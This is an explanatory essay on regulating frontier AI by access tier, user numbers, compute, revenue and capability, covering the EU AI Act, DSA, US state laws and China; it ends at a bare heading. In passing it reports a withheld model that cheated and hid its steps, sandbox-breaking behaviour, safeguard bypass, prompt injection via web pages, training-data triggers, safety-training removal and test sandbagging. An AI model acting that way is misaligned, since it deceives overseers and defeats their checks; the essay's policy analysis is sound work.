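# Regulating Widely Accessible and Restricted Frontier AI Systems

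## What makes an AI system widely accessible or restricted?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers offer these models on very different terms. OpenAI lets anyone use one of its models for free through the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells access to its strongest model but reserves the version with the fewest safeguards for organisations it has vetted. Meta and other developers have released models that anyone can download and keep. Some models are never made available outside the company that trained them.

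Lawmakers have to decide which of these arrangements their rules should cover. People use "open", "public", "free" and "powerful" almost interchangeably to describe them, but a system can be any one of these without being the others.

### Model, system, weights, API, safeguards

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. The developer sets these numbers during training by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them to improve its outputs. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

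An AI system is the whole product people use, including the model, the computers that run it, the interface, and any checks the provider has built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5.6 Luna is the model that answers its free users. Software can also use a model through an application programming interface (API) while the model stays on the provider's servers. A law firm's document tool might send every contract through an API to a model the firm has never had a copy of.

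Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, and monitoring consists of the provider's logs and the staff or software that review them. When a developer publishes the weights, they include the effects of refusal training, but the filters and monitoring remain on the developer's servers.

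Anthropic's top models show how much difference the surrounding system makes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the same design for their November 2026 successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Filters in Fable block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and by its own assessment the safeguards were as robust as before.

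### The access tiers

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three elements. Model aspects are the things a developer can share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs alone. Access styles are the permissions that come with an aspect: sending prompts and reading the answers, inspecting the internals, fine-tuning (further training on new examples), or modifying the model outright. Access groups are the recipients, from the developer's own staff through governments, auditors and researchers to the general public. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) uses the term "access regime" for the full set of arrangements around one model. In its example, a company gives different groups different access to the same model. A government AI safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers can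 fine-tune the model over an API, and the public gets a chat window.

Access tiers compress this into six levels of availability.

| Access tier | Who gets in | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal only | The developer's staff | Whatever their permissions allow, up to changing the weights | Everything, including deleting the model |
| Government only | Public agencies, sometimes in a separate cloud | Send requests, sometimes with fewer safeguards in the way | Identify each agency, patch, revoke; monitor as far as the contract allows |
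| Trusted partners | Organisations the provider or a government has chosen | Use abilities that the public version blocks | Identify each organisation, log its use, patch, revoke |
| Paying customers | Anyone with an account and a means of payment | Chat, build products on the API, sometimes fine-tune | Identify accounts, filter, limit volume, patch, ban |
| Everyone | Anyone with an internet connection, usually with an account | Chat within the provider's limits | Filter, limit, patch, ban; identify users only loosely |
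| Downloadable weights | Anyone with storage and suitable hardware | Run privately, fine-tune, strip safeguards, copy, pass on | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the internal tier, since OpenAI dropped its launch in September 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish broadcaster's report that drew on the *Wall Street Journal*, gave the reasons: the model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat, and did not always disclose the steps it took. For the government tier, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announces access for verified public-sector security teams to Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for US government work. Private organisations can also apply for Mythos 5.2, so the government tier here is a separate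 channel to a model that has other users.

Across the first five rows, the provider knows less and less about who is using the system but keeps nearly all its power to log, filter, patch and switch off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. In the sixth row, where people can download the model, the developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Kembery and colleagues stress that this loss is permanent and has no borders, since people can share the file anywhere and a poor decision in one country creates a risk in all of them. The developer also stops learning how people use the model, so publishing it can reduce what everyone knows about its use even as outsiders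 learn more about the model itself.

Hosting does not give a provider complete control either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protective training from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service. A provider can at least detect such misuse and cut the customer off. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training a less capable model on its answers, a method called distillation. The internal tier depends on keeping the weights secure, and Kembery and colleagues point to security research suggesting that frontier companies might not be able to protect them from sophisticated, state-level attackers.

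Sorting access into tiers also suggests that risk and usefulness rise evenly from one tier to the next, which nobody has established. Kembery and colleagues make this objection to the earlier idea of a "spectrum" between open and closed. They argue that access to different components of different models need not help users in proportion to the access they get, or in the same way in biology as in programming. They wrote in 2024 that evidence on the effects of particular access styles was mostly lacking, and that much of the debate rested on theoretical risks and benefits. The tiers describe who can do what, but how dangerous each tier is depends on the model.

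### Capability, price, number of users, control

Much confusion in debates about AI access comes from treating four separate properties as one: capability (what the model can do), price (what the user pays), distribution scale (how many people or organisations use the system), and control after release (what the provider can still change or stop). Existing products show that each property can vary separately from the others.

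ChatGPT's free version has an enormous number of users but remains under OpenAI's control. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was making GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for everyone on its Free and Go plans within a week, and lifting the limits on ordinary text messages. Those users got a different model without installing or agreeing to anything new, and OpenAI could withdraw it the same way. In terms of control, a free chatbot with a billion users is much closer to a restricted programme than to a downloadable model.

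Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same, but Mythos customers need approval through a verification programme for security or life-sciences work. TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Mythos as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill. Help Net Security reported that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without passing the cybersecurity programme if they use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. In effect, Anthropic has loosened the rules on who can use the model by limiting what they can use it for.

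Fable 5.2 is a very capable model that is on general sale but still tightly controlled. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can use it. *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog Quick Online Tips, notes that the free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus, the tier below it. Price limits access to Fable, as it does for any paid product.

Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B is the opposite case, a capable model that anyone could download. When Meta released it in 2023, it was among the strongest models with public weights, though it is now far behind the frontier. Lermen and colleagues, in work that Toh and Jain cite, undid its safety training with less than $200 of computing. Meta could not have patched their copy, and developers of newer, stronger open-weight models are in the same position. The download was free, but running a model of that size takes expensive hardware that most households lack.

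Rules that target one property can miss the others. A threshold based on the number of users would cover free ChatGPT but not Mythos, and one based on capability would do the reverse. A rule that relied on the provider's ability to switch a model off would work for both but not for Llama.

### Proposals for tiered access

Today's access tiers are mostly business decisions, and several researchers want to replace them with something firmer. Kembery and Reed propose that developers adopt "Responsible Access Policies", under which a company would test what a model can do under each style of access, assess the risk that different categories of user pose, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. They argue partly that generous access can bring in paying customers even where it also helps malicious users, so a company deciding case by case may not choose well. They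 are most cautious about releasing model weights, because a company can't revoke access to weights once it has released them.

Kembery and colleagues, writing for governments as well as companies, recommend modest first steps, with more testing across access styles and coordinated research before any regulation. They consider the harms of excessive caution as well as those of carelessness. Tight restrictions can leave valuable uses undeveloped, concentrate decisions about AI in a few hands, and delay safety research that needs deep access to models. For instance, researchers working on languages with little training data may depend on permission to fine-tune.

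Toh and Jain go further and would take the decision away from developers. They propose three tiers, run by regulators or national AI safety institutes: "AI for Learning", with deliberately limited models open to anyone; "AI for Exploration", with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises; and "Full-Scale Frontier AI", for vetted organisations only and never as downloadable weights. An independent body would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each system would be placed in the highest tier indicated by any one score. A developer could not lower a system's tier by labelling it educational.

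The rule that a system's highest score decides its tier would have large effects. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or copy itself into sub-agents. Level 3, long operation with delegated authority over outside actions, pushes a system toward the vetted-only tier whatever its other scores. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, may be an example. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that each dot runs all the time, acts without a prompt, browses on its own remote computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. OpenAI includes them in a plan that costs $20 a month. On a plain reading, dots belong at or near level 3, and the proposal would restrict a consumer product to vetted organisations. Toh and Jain could reply that users confirm every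 payment, which looks more like the human checkpoints of level 2. Somebody would have to settle that question for every agent on the market, with major consequences for the companies involved.

### How many people use each

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, and Mediasat puts its total audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's earlier weekly figures as 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025, and more than a billion by the end of August 2026. The count of paying users includes business seats, so it is larger than the number of individuals who chose to subscribe.

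Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24 cautions against comparing these figures with OpenAI's. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but not in most weekly ones, so a billion monthly users is a smaller audience than a billion weekly users. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, without separating people from businesses.

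Restricted programmes are much smaller. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations an early Mythos model for defensive security work, had about 200 members after its expansion in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* set out plans to extend Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, dated 21 August, reported that the then-current Mythos model had been added to Claude Security. The figure of 200 therefore covers only one programme at one date, and it counts organisations, each with its own staff and customers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of those partners could affect more than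 100 million people.

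## Why might the same capability call for different rules at different scales?

How often an AI system causes harm depends mostly on how many people use it, while its capability mostly determines how bad the worst case is. A chatbot with a billion weekly users tends to cause frequent, small harms, because even a very unlikely accident will happen to somebody. A vetted programme with 200 members can still cause a rare and enormous harm if its system is very capable.

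The simplest way to compare the two patterns is by their average harm per year, which is the number of users times each user's yearly chance of harm times the severity of each harm.

### A worked comparison

The two systems in this example and their numbers are invented. Tool A is a free chatbot with 50 million users. Each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a harm that costs $200,000, such as ruinous financial advice. System B is a restricted cybersecurity model used by 200 organisations. Each organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a harm that costs $5 billion, such as an attack on a power grid by someone who stole the organisation's login.

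| | Tool A | System B | System B, opened up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 50 million | 200 | 20,000 |
| Yearly chance of harm per user | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harms per year | 500 | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 2 |
| Cost per harm | $200,000 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Average cost per year | $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion |

Tool A and System B cause the same average harm, but they give a regulator very different evidence. Tool A produces about 500 complaints a year, enough for a regulator to spot a pattern, order a change and see whether complaints fall. System B has about an 82% chance of causing no harm in its first ten years. If its true risk were five times higher, that chance would still be about 37%, so a regulator could learn very little from ten years without harm.

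Incident reporting therefore suits Tool A much better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the state governor's request, favours a system in which developers must report harms and users may. Regulators could then learn about harms they had not anticipated. The working group also warns that people often fail to report even where the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. For System B, the first report would arrive after the $5 billion loss. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using computing power to decide which models to regulate, argues more generally that regulators need ways to measure the risk of large, irreversible harm beforehand. Reports of near misses could give some earlier warning, since failed attacks are probably more common than successful ones.

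The last column shows what happens if System B's owner opens it to 20,000 users, each with the same chance of harm. The model is identical, so a test of its abilities would give the same result, but the average cost is 100 times higher.

### Where the multiplication fails

The calculation assumes that every extra user adds the same amount of risk. But the provider vetted the original 200 users, and if anyone with a payment card could join, the 20,000 would include people who would have failed that vetting. The chance of harm per user would probably rise. On the other hand, most newcomers would run less critical systems than a power company does, so their accidents might do less damage. Some would also use the model to repair their own software, a benefit that the table leaves out.

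The calculation also treats each harm as separate, although 50 million users of one chatbot all depend on the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare a system with hundreds of millions of users to a large bank whose failure spreads through the economy. Attackers might bypass the model's safeguards, plant instructions on web pages it reads, or add text to its training data that makes it malfunction when it receives a certain signal. Any of these could disrupt many businesses at once, even if the model had no unusual ability in hacking or biology. Tool A could therefore also cause a rare, very large harm that the table leaves out.

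Shared models can also concentrate harm on the same people. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, warn that when many services use one model, a person it misjudges may be refused a job, then a school place, then a flat. Counting these as three separate harms of $200,000 each would understate the total harm to that person.

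The formula also wrongly gives a risk of zero when a model has no users. *Training Compute Thresholds* finds that user numbers track accidents and, to some extent, misuse. They may not track the theft of a model before release, or misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model on the developer's own servers can pose both risks.

### Cheaper computing puts a capability in more hands

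System B's abilities can spread even if its developer keeps it closed, because training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues identify two reasons why the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls. The performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. Algorithms also improve, and in image classification the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If both rates applied to a frontier model, which is a big assumption, the cost of matching it would halve about every six and a half months. A $100 million training run would then cost $1 million after about three and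 a half years.

Falling training costs have two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a "Capability X" and three groups who each keep their spending constant. The biggest spenders reach X first, ordinary companies reach it some time later, and academics and individuals eventually do too. By then the biggest spenders have more advanced models, so they keep their lead even though X is widely available.

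If X is System B's skill at hacking, restricting System B delays the spread of that skill but doesn't keep it scarce. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the delay to prepare, for example by having leading developers share what they know about dangerous abilities and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leading developers could also use their stronger models for defence, though this won't work for every threat. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

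In some tasks, more computing power eventually stops making a model more useful, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. This happened with reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the leading developers reach the ceiling, their lead can shrink as smaller developers keep improving.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. Large developers have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap between them. The model also assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, but most people use somebody else's product. A developer that publishes its weights spreads the capability at once, however expensive the training was. Their diagrams are conceptual and do not predict how long X would take to spread.

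### Regulating the model

Lawmakers also have to choose what triggers a rule. A model-based rule is triggered by a property of the model, usually its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and data centre operators can check it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rest of the industry would have no extra paperwork. A rule like this could cover System B before it had any users.

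Training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, which weakens thresholds based on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that month, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped it. Both models improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computing power for each answer.

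Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate synthetic training data. They expect different states to give different answers, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends training compute as a cheap first filter for picking out models that regulators would then test. It predicted in May 2024, before o1 was released, that later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Caputo (2025) concedes that targeting compute kept the burden on large companies and away from users, but argues that the conditions that made this possible may be ending.

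A rule could instead apply directly to dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Developers could also choose easy tests, or train a model to do badly on the tests the rule uses.

### Regulating the use

A use-based rule applies to what people do with a system, such as screening job applicants or approving loans, so it suits harms that depend on the setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer probably can't predict how the risks of a bank using its model in Frankfurt will differ from those of a bank using it in London. Many online harms also come from the service around the model, which ranks, recommends and moderates the model's output. Very simple software can do serious damage too. Raman and colleagues mention basic statistical formulas that discriminate in lending and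 hiring, and small systems that help allocate organs for transplant, all of which would fall far below a compute threshold.

Use-based rules, however, can cover a very large number of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advert.

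Some risks also begin before anybody uses the system. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may be deceived themselves. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI that does one job. An impact assessment is far easier to write for a program that sorts CVs than for one that users can ask to do almost anything.

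### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, which applies to a company based on facts about the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They chose spending because it changes more slowly than the technology, and because a high threshold exempts start-ups.

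They argue mainly that many risks come from how a developer behaves, whatever the properties of any one model. Spies might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish its own internal checks. They compare developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It makes sense to regulate each drug separately because a pill that has left the factory does not normally become riskier when its manufacturer makes a mistake.

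Regulating companies rather than models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If developers had to publish safety information with each new model, regulators would have to decide whether a small update qualified. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision that could substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

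One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. A later draft statute by Ball defines two companies as affiliates if one holds 25% of the other's voting interests, which could make it easier to combine their spending.

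The access effect raises a harder problem, because rules for the biggest spenders would miss dangerous models if companies far below the spending threshold could build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this objection may be more serious and say they have no very good answer to it. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would bring new risks. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure to deal with the remaining risks, and warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

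The California working group is also wary of general measures of company size because they can miss small but influential developers, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would leave out those huge firms, but it would still exempt a developer that built a strong model cheaply. The Disruptive Competition Project, an industry association's blog, criticizes New York's RAISE Act for placing every duty on frontier developers and none on the businesses that modify their models or build products with them.

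### Computing power for developers, user numbers for deployers

Suppose a small company built Tool A on a model it rents through an API, and one of the largest developers built System B. Each kind of rule would treat them differently.

| Rule applies to | Tool A | System B with 200 users | Effect of opening System B to 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, by training compute | Covers only the developer of the rented model, if it is large enough | Covered | None |
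| The use, by task | Covered for the listed tasks | Covers the organisations that use it for listed tasks | Many more users to supervise |
| The company, by AI spending | Not covered | Covered | None, unless covered companies must report such decisions |

Opening System B multiplies the average cost by 100 without changing its training compute or its owner's research budget. Toh and Jain see the same gap in existing capability thresholds, which set duties for developers but barely cover who else may obtain the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could partly close this gap, since opening System B is the kind of major decision a covered company might have to report.

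Raman and colleagues suggest measuring scale differently depending on whom a rule covers. Computing power may matter more in rules for developers, and user numbers in rules for deployers, the businesses that build a model into a product or use it internally. They would also consider how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, and which groups bear the harm. A hospital's transplant system might have few users, but the patients on its waiting list can't choose a different one.

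This division of labour makes sense for Tool A, whose small operator knows how many customers it has and has never trained a model. It works less well when one company does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that a law that draws an unclear line between the model and the system around it can give duties to the wrong party or to nobody.

Researchers disagree about how much weight regulators should give to computing power. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that supports compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, another that rejects them as a poor guide to risk, and a third that would use them only alongside more direct measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* supports them but also suggests adding user numbers to catch the most widely used models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises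 the possibility of setting several thresholds and scrutinising any system that meets at least one.

The California working group notes, however, that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can learn how many people use a model only after release, when it is too late to change how the model was trained. Developers of open-weight models cannot track their users, so the working group suggests collecting figures from the websites that host the downloads and the companies that run the models for others.

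## Do the laws count users, computing power, revenue or capability?

Lawmakers have used all four measures. The European Union counts training operations under its AI Act and monthly users under its Digital Services Act. California, New York and Illinois use both training operations and revenue. A US executive order relies on a secret test of a model's hacking ability, and China's main rules on generative AI apply to services that the public can use.

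The EU's computing threshold is 10^25 training operations. The threshold in the three US states is ten times as high, at 10^26.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider has some duties for any general-purpose model it places on the EU market, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the Union, which can be through APIs, downloads, cloud services or apps, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. There is no minimum number of customers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), smaller and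 more efficient versions also count if the larger model they came from met the test.

Heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Under the current wording, in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has such capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific advisers, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The impact criterion allows the Commission to designate a fairly weak model that a great many people depend on.

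A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that a planned model will. The provider can then contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge, its argument has to be based on what the model can do. A company whose very large training run produced a mediocre model might succeed.

When the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

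- the number of parameters (another word for weights);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing used for training, or an estimate of it from cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach among businesses;
- the number of registered end users.

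Annex XIII attaches a number only to business reach, not to end users. The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number does not automatically make it a systemic-risk model, because *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A provider could pass 10,000 business users and remain outside the stricter rules indefinitely if the Commission never opened a case. According to European Commission guidance, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

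The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these thresholds. The online text of Article 51 includes the amendments and still gives 10^25. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement powers, but no change to how systemic-risk models are classified.

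The Omnibus did make user numbers matter more, though indirectly. The Legal 500 reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has exclusive authority over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions. Designation under the Digital Services Act, which is based on user numbers, can therefore decide who enforces the AI Act against a product.

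### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, whatever technology they run on. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* describes it as the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

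The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission relied on user numbers the companies had declared. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives these as about 159 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, 57.2 million for Reddit, and roughly 46.6 million for Roblox, which was less than 2 million above the 45 million threshold. The Commission must end a designation if the service stays under that threshold for a full year.

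The harder question for ChatGPT was what kind of service it is. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they argued for the search engine designation in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission eventually took a similar view, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer prompts by searching the web, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

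OpenAI counted 159.1 million users of ChatGPT search, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. Many people chat with the model without using search. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions and leaves open whether the Commission could designate the chat function separately. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess even without that designation. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a chatbot that never searched the web might have 100 million EU users and still not be a very large search engine.

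An AI feature can also fall under the strict rules without its own designation if it belongs to a designated service. In the autumn of 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could be covered in this way, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, already faces a DSA investigation, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, are another example. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data-access rules to study whether the summaries take readers away from news sites.

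Vermeulen and Lemoine also think a designation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, is no longer far-fetched. That law uses a wider set of measures. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has a large turnover or market value and one of its core services, such as a search engine, has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

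### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states define a frontier model in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives the original version, which covers models trained on broad data, for general use, with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material changes the developer makes. Unlike the EU's preamble, the state definitions do not mention computing used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer that relies heavily on such data might calculate different totals for the same model under state and EU rules.

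These laws then divide developers by revenue. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must publish a full safety framework and send the state government summaries of the risks from internal use. In New York's law, the $500 million threshold applies only to the heaviest duties, and smaller frontier developers still have reporting duties, although The Paypers, a payments news site, describes the law as applying to companies above that threshold.

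Revenue is a rough measure of who can afford to comply. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is not a large frontier developer, even if its model is the most capable in the world. The revenue need not come from AI, so an oil company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would count as large because of its oil sales.

The number of customers does not matter. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a release to one paying customer counts. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds research to these exceptions.

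New York's test was quite different before the state amended it in 2026. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act classed a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

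Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the new definitions, no longer mentions distillation. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing for frontier models and earned $20 million last year would have counted as large under the December version but would not now.

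As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from large developers starting that day, but won't require a safety framework or an independent audit until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them. Since the laws' definitions match, companies don't have to classify each model three times, but a model that falls outside one law will probably fall outside the others.

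### Public access in California and China

California also has a law based on the number of users, the AI Transparency Act. It applies to makers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The duties mainly concern images, video and audio, and include marking them as made by AI. A company's revenue and training compute don't affect whether the law applies, so a small image generator that suddenly became popular could be covered while remaining far outside SB 53.

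China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They set no numerical threshold. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. The definition of a provider includes those who offer services through an API.

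The Measures cover a public service with a hundred users but not a far more powerful model used only internally. Size can still matter for further duties, because a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Cases in between are harder, such as a model sold only to a few hundred companies. Its provider could reasonably argue that it does not serve the public, but the Measures set no number of customers above which a service counts as public.

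### A secret test of hacking ability

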